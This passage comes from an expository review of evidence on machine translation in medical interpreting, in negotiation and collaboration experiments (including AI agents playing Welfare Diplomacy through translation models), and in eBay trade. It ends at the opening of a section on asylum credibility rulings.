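| Ad hoc interpreter | 27 | 22% |
| Nobody | 10 | 20% |

These figures are shares of the errors, not of everything said, so they can't be compared with a machine's error rate per sentence. Among the professionals, training made a large difference, but years of experience did not. Interpreters with at least 100 hours of training made a median of 12 errors per visit, 2% of them potentially consequential. Those with less training made a median of 33, 12% of them potentially consequential. Very roughly, that is one potentially consequential error every four visits for the first group and four per visit for the second.

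A 2015 study split transcripts of consultations into short units and checked each one for errors. Ad hoc interpreters got 54% of the units wrong, while professional interpreters got 25% wrong in person and 23% wrong by video, according to HospiMedica's *Trained Medical Interpreters Can Reduce Treatment Errors*. Doctors rated only 7.1% of the errors, about two per visit on average, as moderately or highly significant. Many errors were omissions. *Interpretation inaccuracies in pain communication between Hmong patients and clinicians* reports that the most common inaccuracies in recorded consultations were omission and "editorialising", where interpreters insert their own reading of what someone said.

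Professional interpreters also make errors, so a translation program could make a fair number of small errors and still match their accuracy. In many clinics, the realistic alternative to the program is a relative or no interpreter.

### LingualAI against certified interpreters

The most careful comparison so far is *Evaluating LingualAI* (Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a Houston study of an app that the researchers' own university had developed. LingualAI uses a chain of separate programs, with an extra step that refines the transcript before translation by drawing on the earlier dialogue and a medical vocabulary.

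The researchers scripted three ear, nose and throat consultations totaling 33 lines, with 18 in English for the clinician and 15 in Spanish for the patient. Native speakers recorded every line twice. LingualAI translated each recording, and two certified medical interpreters each translated every line. Nine bilingual clinicians scored the audio from 1 to 5 on 12 qualities without being told which translations came from the app.

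The main analysis was a test of non-inferiority, the method that Martos and colleagues used for Spanish discharge instructions. An ordinary significance test can find no difference simply because a study is small, so a non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on the newcomer. The researchers fix the margin in advance and then calculate

Δ = average human score − average AI score

along with an upper bound on Δ, set so that it would fall below the true gap only 5% of the time. The AI passes if this upper bound is below the margin. Singh and colleagues set the margin at 0.30 points, partly because their clinicians thought a difference of that size would begin to affect their confidence in a translation without changing its literal meaning.

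| Quality | Gap (human − AI) | Upper bound | Below 0.30? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminology | 0.07 | 0.18 | Yes |
| Adequacy of meaning | 0.13 | 0.23 | Yes |
| Completeness | 0.14 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Vocabulary | 0.18 | 0.32 | No |
| Grammar | 0.21 | 0.34 | No |
| Cultural appropriateness | 0.39 | 0.64 | No |
| Pacing | 0.40 | 0.55 | No |
| Clarity | 0.50 | 0.72 | No |
| Overall quality | 0.58 | 0.81 | No |
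| Intonation and rhythm | 0.59 | 0.81 | No |
| Clinical confidence | 0.61 | 0.84 | No |
| Fluency of speech | 1.13 | 1.49 | No |

LingualAI fails on grammar because, although the measured gap of 0.21 is inside the margin, the data cannot rule out a true gap of 0.34. Passing does not mean that the app was as good as the interpreters. On adequacy of meaning, the interpreters did slightly better, and one of the two statistical analyses found the difference significant, but it was too small to count under the chosen margin. Martos and colleagues had used a stricter margin of 0.20, and when Singh and colleagues applied that to their first two scenarios, only terminology passed.

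An average can also hide a rare dangerous error. If LingualAI had reversed the meaning of one of the 33 lines, and every rater had given that line a score of 1 where the interpreters got about 4.8, its average for meaning would have fallen by roughly 0.12 (3.8 ÷ 33). That is almost the whole gap the researchers measured, and LingualAI would probably still have passed. There is no sign that this happened, since a review of the raters' comments found that most of the remaining errors concerned delivery, such as misplaced pauses and a flat tone. But a hospital would also want a count of harmful errors, which the study doesn't give.

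The raters agreed only modestly, and some dropped out, so eight scored the first scenario and four scored the last. Many could presumably recognise the synthetic voice, which may have lowered LingualAI's scores, especially for delivery. That bias would make its results for terminology and meaning more impressive. The poor delivery scores may soon be out of date, because newer models translate speech directly and can carry over a speaker's intonation.

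LingualAI took 9.7 seconds on average to translate each message. Singh and colleagues describe this as a normal conversational pause, but it seems longer than that. Over 33 lines, it adds up to more than five minutes of waiting. Hospitals are still interested because LingualAI costs 3 or 4 US cents for ten minutes of conversation, compared with $6.90 to $10.60 for an interpreter by phone or video.

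### Google Translate's voice app in six languages

Doctors often speak in incomplete sentences, unlike actors reading a script. *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026) used 14 passages of doctors' speech from recordings of real outpatient visits, with "um" and abandoned sentences left in. The passages averaged 78.5 words. In early 2026 an investigator read each one aloud into Google Translate on an iPhone, once for each of six languages. One interpreter per language interpreted the same passages from the original recordings.

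Professional translators translated all the results back into English, and two researchers compared them with the originals. A clinician then decided which errors mattered clinically, without knowing the language or whether a machine had produced the translation.

| Language | App: clinically wrong | Interpreter: clinically wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2 of 14 (14%) | 0 |
| Vietnamese | 2 of 14 (14%) | 1 of 14 (7%) |
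| Amharic | 4 of 14 (29%) | 3 of 14 (21%) |
| Arabic | 5 of 14 (36%) | 0 |
| Swahili | 7 of 14 (50%) | 0 |
| Burmese | 8 of 14 (57%) | 0 |
| All six | 28 of 84 (33%) | 4 of 84 (5%) |

In one passage, a doctor's "every morning even if you don't have a headache" became "if you don't have a headache every morning", so the instruction to take a medicine daily no longer made sense. In another, an explanation of autoimmune disease, in which the body attacks itself, became advice about "self-prevention".

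The figures for Burmese and Swahili are inconsistent. The clinician was supposed to review only passages that the researchers had already marked as linguistically wrong, so clinical errors can't outnumber linguistic ones. Yet the published table lists eight clinical and four linguistic errors for the app's Burmese, and seven and five for its Swahili. If the linguistic counts are right, the app made at most 22 clinically significant errors in 84 passages, or 26%. That is still about five times the interpreters' rate, so the overall finding holds, but the exact percentages for those two languages are unreliable.

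The comparison has other weaknesses. After a joint trial on 20 passages, one researcher checked the app's translations and the other checked the interpreters', so if one researcher was stricter, that could look like a difference between machine and human. An error in the translation back into English would also count against the app or interpreter being tested. The 33% is a rate per passage, so the rate per sentence would be much lower.

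The Amharic interpreter made linguistic errors in nine of the 14 passages, and the app made them in six. The interpreter made clinically significant errors in three passages, and the app in four. Feinberg and colleagues warn against generalising from one person. All the interpreters had completed a recognised four-week course, but none was certified by the US national board. A hospital that replaced this Amharic interpreter with the app would lose little accuracy on these passages, but replacing the Arabic interpreter would increase the number of passages with clinically significant errors from none to five.

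The test also ran in one direction only, from doctor to patient, although a diagnosis often depends on what the patient says. A study cited by Singh and colleagues tested three free translation apps in both directions in February 2021. Raters accepted between 68% and 84% of phrases translated from English into Spanish, but only 36% to 41% of those translated into English from Spanish or Mandarin, possibly because the apps were worse at recognising speech in those languages. LingualAI, by contrast, conveyed terminology and meaning in both directions when tested in Spanish. Nobody appears to have tested recent software in both directions in Burmese or Swahili.

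### Chinese consultations translated into Japanese

The best source on patients' own speech in real consultations is a study from a hospital in Taiwan. For *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation*, Chao, Huang and colleagues (2026) recorded 2,450 utterances from 20 heart and lung consultations. Between April and September 2025, they translated all of them into Japanese with ChatGPT (GPT-4o), Google Translate and UD Talk, a Japanese captioning app.

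An investigator picked 40 utterances, leaving out any that all three programs had translated identically, and eight medical interpreters scored the translations for accuracy from 0 to 5. ChatGPT's median score was 5, and the other two programs' was 2. Japanese residents of Taiwan rated 25 utterances for satisfaction. According to the text of the paper, their median scores for each program matched the interpreters', but a table swaps the scores of ChatGPT and UD Talk, apparently by mistake. Because the investigator chose utterances on which the programs differed, the scores cannot show how often any of the programs would fail in an ordinary consultation.

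The gap between ChatGPT and the other two tools is still large enough to be meaningful. One patient's relative stumbled over the Chinese term for a kidney test result, literally "kidney index". Google Translate and UD Talk both produced a Japanese sentence about a kidney and an index finger, while ChatGPT correctly referred to kidney function. UD Talk relies mainly on Google's translation technology, and 87% of its translations were identical to Google's, so the study effectively compared two systems.

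ChatGPT had advantages that it would lack in a clinic. The researchers typed in transcripts that people had already prepared, with each speaker labelled and the department noted, so the program didn't have to recognise speech. UD Talk did, because its input was an assistant reading the transcripts aloud.

The interpreters liked the way ChatGPT clarified implied meaning and repaired broken sentences, but such repairs can also change the meaning. In the kidney example, the relative said only that the patient really couldn't have any more injections. In ChatGPT's Japanese, the relative says that someone told them this, which a doctor might take for another doctor's instruction. The paper presents this as the correct translation. It also includes no human interpreter's version for comparison, so the medians of 5 and 2 can be used to rank the programs but not to judge how close the better one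 comes to a professional.

### What patients prefer

Mass General Brigham's *Artificial Intelligence for Language Access in Surgical Care* (2026) describes a study by researchers in Boston, published in NEJM Catalyst in early 2026. In it, 23 Spanish-speaking surgical patients watched simulated postoperative consultations, some with an AI interpreter and some with a human interpreter on video, and were then interviewed about what they thought of the AI interpreter. The AI product was No Barrier (Pennic, *NEJM Catalyst Study Validates No Barrier’s Hybrid AI-Human Model*, 2026).

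The patients valued the AI for speed, convenience and privacy in routine exchanges, but preferred the human for complex or emotional conversations because of the human's empathy and cultural understanding. They weren't sure that the AI could handle dialect or emotion. With the human interpreter, they worried about delays on the video link and whether everything was being passed on faithfully. Many wanted to choose for themselves, and Paone (2026), in *Study examines perceptions of AI and RVI language interpretation tools*, quotes the researchers' conclusion that "patient agency emerged as a dominant theme".

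Privacy is an argument for software, since a patient may not want a stranger, let alone a relative, to hear about an infection or a pregnancy. The study is weaker evidence on whether patients can safely rely on AI, because its participants watched the conversations instead of taking part, and the conversations were in the language that translation software handles best after English.

### What an interpreter does besides translating

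If a doctor asks about allergies and the patient lists foods she dislikes, an interpreter can interrupt to tell the doctor that she misunderstood the question. A translation program will normally translate the list. *Toward Machine Interpreting* (2025), which compares speech translation with research on human interpreters, says that machine translation researchers have largely neglected skills such as awareness of the situation, adaptation to culture, and preventing and recovering from errors.

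None of these tests measured whether an interpreter noticed a misunderstanding and cleared it up. LingualAI's raters scored cultural appropriateness, but only line by line. In the voice-app study, the interpreters worked from recordings. In one passage, the doctor tells a patient "you got that study, the DVT", meaning a scan for blood clots in the leg. An interpreter in the room could have asked what the doctor meant. Both tests therefore probably understate what a good interpreter adds.

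Still, human interpreters do not always step in when they could. One study in Kwan and colleagues' review looked at errors made by clinicians who spoke the patient's language badly. In visits with a hospital interpreter, 42% of those errors occurred when the interpreter failed to correct the clinician. Interpreters who do step in can also distort what is said, as the research on editorialising shows.

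Singh and colleagues propose that the software handle routine exchanges while a certified interpreter supervises. The interpreter would take over for serious decisions or emotional conversations, when the software reports low confidence, or when either party asks. They have not tested this arrangement. It would depend heavily on the software flagging its own doubtful translations, and it would save much money only if one interpreter could follow several conversations at once.

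Studies of AI interpreters also haven't tested whether patients end up healthier, though some studies of human interpreters have. In one that Kwan and colleagues describe, 24.3% of patients who had no interpreter at admission or discharge were back in hospital within 30 days, compared with 14.9% of those who had one both times. Three other studies found no link with readmission, and patients who get an interpreter may differ from those who don't in ways that affect their health. The evidence on consent to surgery is stronger. After one hospital put interpreter phones at the bedside, the share of patients with limited English who gave adequate informed consent rose from 29% to 54%. Researchers could run the same before-and-after study with an AI interpreter, and a hospital would learn more from it than from another set of ratings.

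### Interpreter errors that reach the medical record

An interpreting error can outlast the conversation if it gets into the patient's notes. Many doctors now use an AI scribe, a program that listens to the consultation and drafts the note. Rabotin (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, describes how two of these scribes handled 20 deliberate interpreter errors. Three medical students, all native Spanish speakers, acted out five scripted consultations as patient, clinician and interpreter. The researchers played the recordings to both scribes in August 2025.

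One scribe carried 11 of the 20 errors (55%) into its notes and the other carried 12 (60%). Of the ten errors in interpreting the patient's words, the scribes reproduced eight and ten respectively, compared with three and two of the ten errors in interpreting the clinician's. Omissions were the type most likely to be carried into the notes. In one scene, a parent said that a child coughed at night and wheezed, and the interpreter left out the wheezing. One scribe also left it out, but the other included it, presumably from the parent's Spanish. A scribe that can process both languages could therefore correct some interpreter errors, though neither product did so reliably.

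The researchers planted the errors, so the percentages don't measure how many real notes are wrong. They also depend on a judgment about which cases count as an interpreter error carried into the note. In one script, the clinician asked about black stools, a possible sign of internal bleeding, and about bright red blood. The interpreter asked only about the blood, and the patient said no. Both notes recorded that the patient had denied having black stools, and Rabotin's team counted this as a carried-over error. Without such borderline cases, the rates would be 45% and 55%.

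Some of the errors that the team counted as not carried over into the notes may be harder to discover. In one scene the clinician told the patient to take two extra-strength Tylenol tablets every six hours, and the interpreter said every four. A patient who followed that advice around the clock would take about 6 grams of paracetamol a day, above the usual adult limit of 4 grams. Both scribes correctly wrote "every six hours", so anyone reading the notes later would have no reason to suspect that the patient had heard a different instruction.

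## Experiments on negotiation and cooperation through machine translation

In a negotiation, each message depends on the ones before it, so a mistranslated offer can change later replies and eventually the deal. Scoring each message separately does not measure these effects. Some researchers have instead asked people, and recently AI agents, to work together on a task through translation software, and measured what the group achieved.

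### A diplomacy game with AI players

Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae (2026), in *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?*, had seven AI agents play a version of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven European powers move armies and fleets to compete for cities called supply centres. Players exchange private messages before they move, and they do not have to keep their promises. In the ordinary game, a power wins by capturing 18 centres, which rewards conquest.

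The researchers used Welfare Diplomacy, a variant that Mukobi and colleagues introduced in 2023, in which peace pays. At the end of each game year, every power earns

welfare points = supply centres − military units

A power with five centres and three units earns two points. If it disbands a unit, it earns three but has fewer units to defend itself. The powers would all gain by disarming together, but one that disarms alone risks being attacked. The game stops after a fixed number of years, and each player tries to maximise its own total, so several can do well at once. Mohammed and colleagues set the length at four years. Each year had three phases with five rounds of messages each, for a total of 60 rounds per game.

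Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, played all seven powers. England, Italy, Russia and Turkey read and wrote English. Germany, France and Austria used German in some games, French in others and Arabic in the rest. A translation model translated every message between the two groups. The researchers tried five small open models as translators: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Aya Expanse 8B, Gemma 3 12B and EuroLLM 22B, where the number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters. They ran each combination of language and translation model five times, for a total of 75 translated games. For comparison, they also ran games in a single language, games without messages, and games in which the players sent only a greeting and a random number.

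They measured both mean welfare, which is the average number of points per power, and Nash welfare, which is the geometric mean and is lower when the points are unevenly spread. If two powers have four points each, both measures equal 4. If one has seven and the other has one, mean welfare is still 4 but Nash welfare is √7, or about 2.6.

The researchers also measured coordination in two ways. They counted orders that failed, for example because two units blocked each other or a fleet did not carry an army as planned, and they counted conflicts, places on the map that several units tried to occupy at once. They scored the translations with CometQE, a program that estimates quality without comparing the translation to a correct version.

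Welfare was higher when the players exchanged meaningful messages than when they exchanged noise or nothing, so bad translation could have lowered it. Yet welfare stayed fairly stable across languages and translation models, while coordination varied much more. Translation tended to produce more failed orders and conflicts than play in a single language in the Arabic and French games, but fewer in the German games. Welfare may have held steady because a power's points depend largely on how many units it decides to keep, whereas two armies that collide may lose only a move. Four years may also be too short for wasted moves to lead to lost cities.

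### What the quality scores missed

Into Arabic, Llama 2 had an average quality score of 55.2 and EuroLLM 80.2, but across the 75 games a translation model's score correlated only weakly with how well the players coordinated. To find out what did matter for coordination, the researchers used software to count seven kinds of change between the original messages and the translations. The table shows how the number of each in a game correlated with the quality score and with coordination. A correlation of 1 or −1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means none.

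| Change in translation | Cases | Quality score | Failed orders | Conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added a note such as "here is the translation" | 2,142 | −0.93 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Changed a four-digit number, such as a year | 79 | −0.89 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| Became far longer or shorter | 31 | −0.83 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Gained or lost a question mark | 29 | −0.77 | −0.10 | −0.11 |
| Changed an acronym | 2,216 | −0.45 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
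| Turned "disarmament" into "armament" | 46 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Used more formal wording | 323 | 0.09 | −0.27 | −0.25 |

Stray notes were associated with very low quality scores, probably because the weakest models added most of them, but the players coordinated just as well in games full of them. Games in which "disarmament" was more often translated as its opposite had more failed orders and more conflicts, and both links were statistically significant, but the quality score hardly changed. In one of these games, an English-speaking power wrote that it looked forward to "coordinated efforts toward welfare and disarmament" in the winter, and the Arabic translation said "welfare and armament".

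A correlation of 0.34 corresponds to only about 12% of the variation in conflicts from game to game (0.34² ≈ 0.12), and 46 reversals in 75 games is less than one per game. The calculation also pools the three languages. If most of the reversals happened in Arabic, where the published example comes from, the correlation could partly reflect other things that went wrong in Arabic. Mohammed and colleagues stress that their findings are correlations and don't establish causes. A direct test would replay the same games with correct translations and reverse only this one word.

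The German result is even harder to interpret. Mohammed and colleagues suggest that translation from German helped because it made messages more formal. For example, a translated message might say "It is in our mutual interest" where an English-speaking player would write "Let's stick to the deal". But formal wording increased only in the German games, so its correlation with good coordination largely reflects the fact that those games went better. Neither correlation remained significant after the researchers corrected for testing many pairs of measures.

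Their list of formal phrases also includes "peaceful coexistence", "non-aggression pact" and "mutual trust", while the informal list has "cool" and "no worries". A count based on these lists may measure how peaceful a message is as much as how formal it is. In the published example, a power calls its demilitarised zone "sacred", a literal translation of the German "heilig", so the solemn tone came from the player rather than the software.

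All seven players were also copies of one model, so they shared habits that human delegations would not. The same three powers always used the foreign language, and a power's position on the map affects how often its units collide with others. The translation models were small, the oldest was from 2023, and none was comparable to the leading systems of late 2026. Their prompt contained only the message to translate, so it did not include the meaning of "WP" (welfare points). A short glossary might have prevented many acronym errors, since Moerman and colleagues found that adding a few good examples to a prompt greatly improved a small model's Tigrinya.

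### Counting the people in a text

In a simpler test, Mohammed and colleagues checked whether a translation still makes clear which words refer to the same person. They took 360 short English texts, each about one person, such as an architect who thinks her day is going well and is happy to discuss her career. Four of the models translated the texts into Arabic, Russian and Romanian. Native speakers then counted the people in each translation, where the correct answer was always one.

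| Translation model | Quality score (Arabic / Russian / Romanian) | Correct counts (Arabic / Russian / Romanian) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.2 / 80.5 / 80.4 | 68.6% / 84.7% / 79.4% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 80.1 / 83.4 / 85.0 | 75.0% / 80.6% / 81.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 79.0 / 83.2 / 85.4 | 87.2% / 88.6% / 88.1% |
| EuroLLM 22B | 81.0 / 83.7 / 85.6 | 76.9% / 80.6% / 77.8% |

EuroLLM had the highest quality score in every language, but readers miscounted the people in about a fifth of its translations. They made this mistake less often with Gemma 3, which had slightly lower quality scores, but still in about one translation in eight.

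Most errors made one person seem to be two. A translation might give the architect a feminine form in the first sentence and a masculine one in the second, or change "her" to "his" halfway through. Each sentence is correct by itself, which may be why overall quality scores don't reflect the problem. In a contract, the same error could make it unclear whether one supplier or two had accepted an obligation.

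The percentages depend partly on the readers, who were volunteers from the researchers' own group. Speakers of some languages conventionally use a masculine job title for a woman, and a reader who accepts this usage will count one person where a stricter reader counts two. The ranking of the models is more reliable, because the readers saw all the models' translations shuffled together.

### Agreeing on names for things

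Experiments with people had found similar trouble with shared terms two decades earlier. In *Effects of machine translation on collaborative work*, Yamashita and Ishida (2006) studied eight pairs of people from China, Korea and Japan. The pairs worked both in English, their shared second language, and in their native languages, using a chat program with built-in machine translation. *Analyzing Referring Behavior in Machine Translation-mediated Communication* describes a task of this kind, in which two people repeatedly match the same abstract figures by chat.

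People who share a language get faster at such tasks. They might begin with "the one that looks like a man kneeling with his arms out" and after a few rounds write only "the kneeling man". They also reuse each other's wording, which confirms that they mean the same figure. Yamashita and Ishida found that machine translation disrupted both habits. The software did not translate a term the same way throughout the conversation, so partners could not rely on short names. It also translated differently in each direction, so a partner who repeated a phrase exactly could seem to have said something new.

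Negotiators rely on such short names too, and a phrase like "the northern zone" may stand for an hour of discussion. The acronym errors in Welfare Diplomacy are a modern example of this problem. In one message, the French translation changed a player's name for a pact from "MAP" to "PNA". The software of 2006 was far worse than today's, and a language model can now keep its terms consistent, but only if the developer gives it the whole conversation.

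Machine-translated conversation gets harder with a third language. *Difficulties in establishing common ground in multiparty groups using machine translation* (Yamashita, Inaba and colleagues, 2009) studied groups of three, with one member each from China, Korea and Japan, doing similar tasks. The researchers concluded that listeners need common ground with one another as well as with the speaker, and need to follow what passes between the speaker and the other listeners. Translation hides much of this, since a Korean participant cannot read the Chinese version of a message and so cannot tell that it differs from the Korean one. Machine-translated talks between several delegations have the same weakness.

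### Translation compared with English, and with nothing

Whether machine translation helps a group depends on how its members would otherwise communicate. In *Machine translation vs. common language*, Wang and colleagues (2013) had pairs of one American and one native Mandarin speaker from China brainstorm either in English or in their own languages through translation software. The software helped the Mandarin speakers produce ideas, but both sides found translated messages harder to understand than English ones. The researchers suggested translating in only one direction, so that non-native English speakers would write in their own language but read English messages untranslated.

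Zhang, Owusu and colleagues (2022), in *Facilitating Global Team Meetings Between Language-Based Subgroups*, used a similar arrangement and compared translation with having no information at all. They formed 20 teams of four from people at one US university. Each team had two native English speakers and two native Mandarin speakers, and had to choose the best of four candidates for a research job. Each candidate's CV had seven entries, and the best candidate was the one with the most entries that met the job's criteria. The researchers divided the entries among the team so that neither pair could find the answer alone:

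| Qualifying entries | Yang | Chen | Alex | Taylor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen by the Mandarin speakers | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Seen by the English speakers | 0 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |

The Mandarin speakers would favour Yang based on their own files, and the English speakers would favour Alex based on theirs. Only a team that pooled its information would see that Chen was best.

The pairs first discussed the candidates by text chat for 15 minutes in their own language. In ten of the teams, each pair then spent ten minutes reading the other pair's chat. The English speakers got a machine translation from Mandarin, and the Mandarin speakers got the original English. In the other ten teams, the pairs did not exchange chats. All the teams then met for 15 minutes in English.

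Four of the ten teams with an exchange chose Chen, and none of the ten without one did. The sample is small, but if the four correct teams had fallen at random among the 20, all four would have been in the half with the exchange about 4% of the time, and all in the same half, either one, about 9% of the time. The transcripts also support the result. In teams that had exchanged chats, members more often gave a fact from a CV together with what it implied about the candidate (1.61 times per person against 0.87). They also rated communication clearer (6.32 out of 7 against 5.63).

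The researchers built their own neural translation system, which scored 23.6 on BLEU in a public test from 2018, below Bansal and colleagues' usability threshold of 30, though the texts were different. The English speakers rated the translated chats 4.46 out of 7 for comprehensibility, while the Mandarin speakers gave the English originals 5.93. The rough translation was evidently good enough for people to learn that the other pair had different information, which they could ask about in the meeting.

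The experiment shows that a translated record is better than no record, but it does not isolate the effect of translation, because the teams that exchanged chats also had ten more minutes with the material and read more of the evidence. A third set of teams with professionally translated chats would have shown how much the translation errors hurt the teams' results.

Confidence was a poor indicator of whether a team had chosen correctly. Members of teams that had exchanged chats averaged 6.22 out of 7 for confidence. Members of the other teams, all of which chose wrongly, averaged 5.85, but the difference was not statistically significant. Six teams chose wrongly even after an exchange, and their members averaged 5.88. Two delegations may likewise leave a translated meeting sure that they have agreed when they have not.

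### Who gets the blame

In *How Beliefs about the Presence of Machine Translation Impact Multilingual Collaborations*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2014) tested how much it matters whether readers blame a badly worded message on the writer or on the translation software. They paired 32 native English speakers with 32 native Mandarin speakers who also knew English. In each pair, one partner used text chat to guide the other along a route on a map. The partners' maps differed slightly so that misunderstandings were bound to occur.

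In half the pairs, the Mandarin speaker typed Chinese and Google Translate turned it into English, while in the other half they typed English directly. The researchers told half the English speakers that software was translating and the other half that it wasn't, whether or not this was true. Every English speaker believed what they were told. The design therefore separates the effect of translation from the effect of believing that software was translating.

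Whether or not software was translating, English speakers who believed it was blamed their partner less for misunderstandings than those who didn't (1.28 against 1.64 out of 7). They also liked their partner more (5.21 against 4.42). English speakers blamed the quality of the messages most (5.77) when software was translating and they knew it.

Their willingness to work with the partner again followed a different pattern. When the partner was typing in English, people who wrongly believed that software was translating rated their willingness at 4.97, compared with 3.27 for those who knew the truth. When Google Translate was in use, the belief made almost no difference (4.02 against 4.00). Gao and colleagues suspect that people who expected machine output were pleasantly surprised by a person's imperfect English, but not by actual machine output.

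Telling people about the software therefore protects their partner's reputation, but may not make them more eager to continue. These results come from about eight English speakers in each of the four conditions, using software whose mistakes were often obvious. Today's translations are more fluent, so a label on the screen may not be enough to make a reader suspect that a refusal has been mistranslated.

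The partners also had no reason to distrust each other, and they placed little blame on each other in any condition. In hostile talks, a label can do harm too, because it lets a party that made a threat blame the software for it.

### Language without translation

Some apparent effects of translation may be effects of the language used. Sinha, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *The Language of Bargaining*, had AI models bargain with each other in English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati, without translation. They ran 4,320 games, 30 for each combination of game, language and pair of models. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all much less capable than those of late 2026.

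In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Models accepted 93.1% of the time in English, compared with 88.3% in Hindi, 86.7% in Punjabi and 84.4% in Gujarati. The differences from English were statistically significant for Punjabi and Gujarati. Opening offers averaged 43.3 units in English and 38.0 in Punjabi. When models haggled over a price, the language made no significant difference to how much the buyer or seller gained, although it took slightly longer in Punjabi. In a game of exchanging resources, models traded more in all three Indian languages than in English (about 18.7 units against 16.1) but earned similar payoffs.

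Mohammed and colleagues also ran games entirely in German, French or Arabic, to separate the effects of translation from differences in how agents bargain in each language. For example, if an agent bargaining in Punjabi with an English-speaking one opened with a low offer, a perfect translation would convey that offer, and anyone who compared the outcome with an all-English negotiation might wrongly blame the translation.

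The effect of language in Sinha and colleagues' study is uncertain because the models in the Indian-language games were told to speak and bargain only in that language, while those in the English games were given no such instruction. The instruction itself may have changed the models' behaviour. The researchers tried other wordings in the ultimatum game, including one in the target language's own script, and got broadly similar results. They also warn that the models' behaviour is not evidence of how Punjabi or Gujarati speakers bargain.

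*The Language of Bargaining* makes stronger claims about the role of language in some sections than in others. The abstract, which the machine-learning conference ICML also published, describes the choice of language only as "correlated to" outcomes. The introduction calls language an active component of strategic reasoning. The conclusion links it to shifts in how the gains are divided, though the tests give little support for that link.

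### Translation and trade on eBay

The best evidence of an economic effect comes from online shopping. In 2014 eBay replaced Bing Translator with its own system, at first mainly between English and Spanish. Three experts accepted 90% of sampled item-title translations, up from 82%, according to MIT News. *Does machine translation affect international trade?* (Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu, 2019) found that the change increased exports on the platform by 10.9%. Brynjolfsson compared the effect on trade in the goods studied to making the world 26% smaller, as quoted in MIT Hong Kong Innovation Node's *When machine learning packs an economic punch*.

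In this case, unlike in Welfare Diplomacy, better translation led to a better outcome, partly because the buyers needed very little from it. ChannelX (2019) reported that the new system changed only search queries and listing titles. A shopper in Mexico could search in Spanish, find an American seller's goods, and then check the photograph and the price. Much of the gain probably came from buyers finding goods they couldn't find before, and nobody had to negotiate through the software.

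The errors also did little harm. A bad title loses a sale, or leads to a purchase that the buyer can usually return, and each sale is separate. Over millions of listings, the good translations outweigh the bad ones. In an agreement between two governments, correct clauses don't make up for a wrong one. Suppose an agreement has ten clauses, all of which must be right, and each independently has the same chance of an acceptable translation as an eBay title. At 82%, the chance that all ten are acceptable is about 14% (0.82¹⁰). At 90%, it is about 35%. The improvement more than doubles the chance of an agreement without errors, but about two in three such agreements would still contain at least one.

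Buyers and sellers on eBay also want to understand each other, because both gain from the sale. Adversaries may prefer to read an ambiguous sentence in their own favour, or to treat a clumsy one as an insult. They may not get a chance to correct the impression, and a mistranslation that reads as a threat can provoke a real threat in reply.

### Bargaining between people

In every human experiment described here, both sides wanted the same result, whether they were matching figures, sharing ideas, choosing a candidate or following a route. None had people with opposing interests bargain through translation software. AI players competed in Welfare Diplomacy, but they are a doubtful substitute for people who resent a low offer or suspect a trick.

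A bargaining experiment in a single language gives some idea of what translation puts at risk. In *Language of Bargaining* (Heddaya, Dworkin and colleagues, 2023), pairs of people negotiated the price of a house. The buyer privately valued it at $235,000 and the seller at $225,000, and neither earned a bonus unless they reached a deal. Some pairs could only type numbers to each other, while others talked over an audio link.

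| | Numbers only | Talking |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiations | 230 | 178 |
| Reached agreement | 90.0% | 97.2% |
| Average price | $229,900 | $229,800 |
| Standard deviation of prices | $10,400 | $3,100 |
| New offers made | 17.9 | 6.1 |
| Minutes taken | 9.5 | 6.5 |

Pairs who could talk reached agreement more often and with far fewer offers. Their prices varied much less from pair to pair, although talking did not change the average price. They achieved this mostly by giving reasons, comparing the house with others and signalling that they were willing to compromise. Translation software can distort all of these even when it copies every price correctly. If a translation were useless, the parties could still exchange price offers and would agree nine times out of ten. A misleading translation could do more damage, for instance by turning "I can't go above 230" into "I won't pay 230".

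Researchers could measure that damage by repeating the house exercise with buyers and sellers who share no language. Some pairs would have a professional interpreter, some would have translation software, and some could exchange only numbers. Each missed deal would waste $10,000, the gap between the two private values, so the experiment would measure the harm from mistranslation in dollars, which translation quality scores don't do.

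## Asylum and border cases in which machine translation went wrong

Many refugees flee without papers that prove what happened to them, so an asylum claim often rests on the applicant's own account. Applicants usually give that account more than once. In the US, an applicant may tell it to a border agent and an asylum officer, write it in an application, and finally tell it to an immigration judge. Each version may go through a different interpreter, translator or app. Officials compare the versions and may deny the claim over a contradiction, even one that a translation program introduced.

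### How a translation error becomes a contradiction

The U.S. Code's *Asylum* section requires applicants to prove their claims. Testimony alone can be enough, but only if the official deciding the case finds it credible, persuasive and specific. In judging credibility, the official may compare written and oral statements, "whenever made and whether or not under oath", and may consider any inconsistency, whether or not it "goes to the heart of the applicant's claim". Congress added this rule in 2005.

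Under the rule, officials must also consider all the circumstances, including those in which the applicant made each statement. According to an appeal ruling published by FindLaw, judges must also consider the applicant's explanation for an apparent contradiction. An applicant can therefore attribute a contradiction to a translation error, but only if someone has noticed the error.

Inconsistent dates can decide a case. In *Singh v. Bondi* (2025), the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the refusal of Dharwinder Singh, an applicant from India. After crossing the Mexican border, Singh had told a border agent that he left his village in April 2013. At his hearing in 2018, he testified that political opponents had attacked him in India in August and November 2013. The immigration judge disbelieved him because of this contradiction. Singh said his smuggler had told him to give false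 dates, so translation was not the cause, but a program that changed one month into another could have produced the same contradiction.

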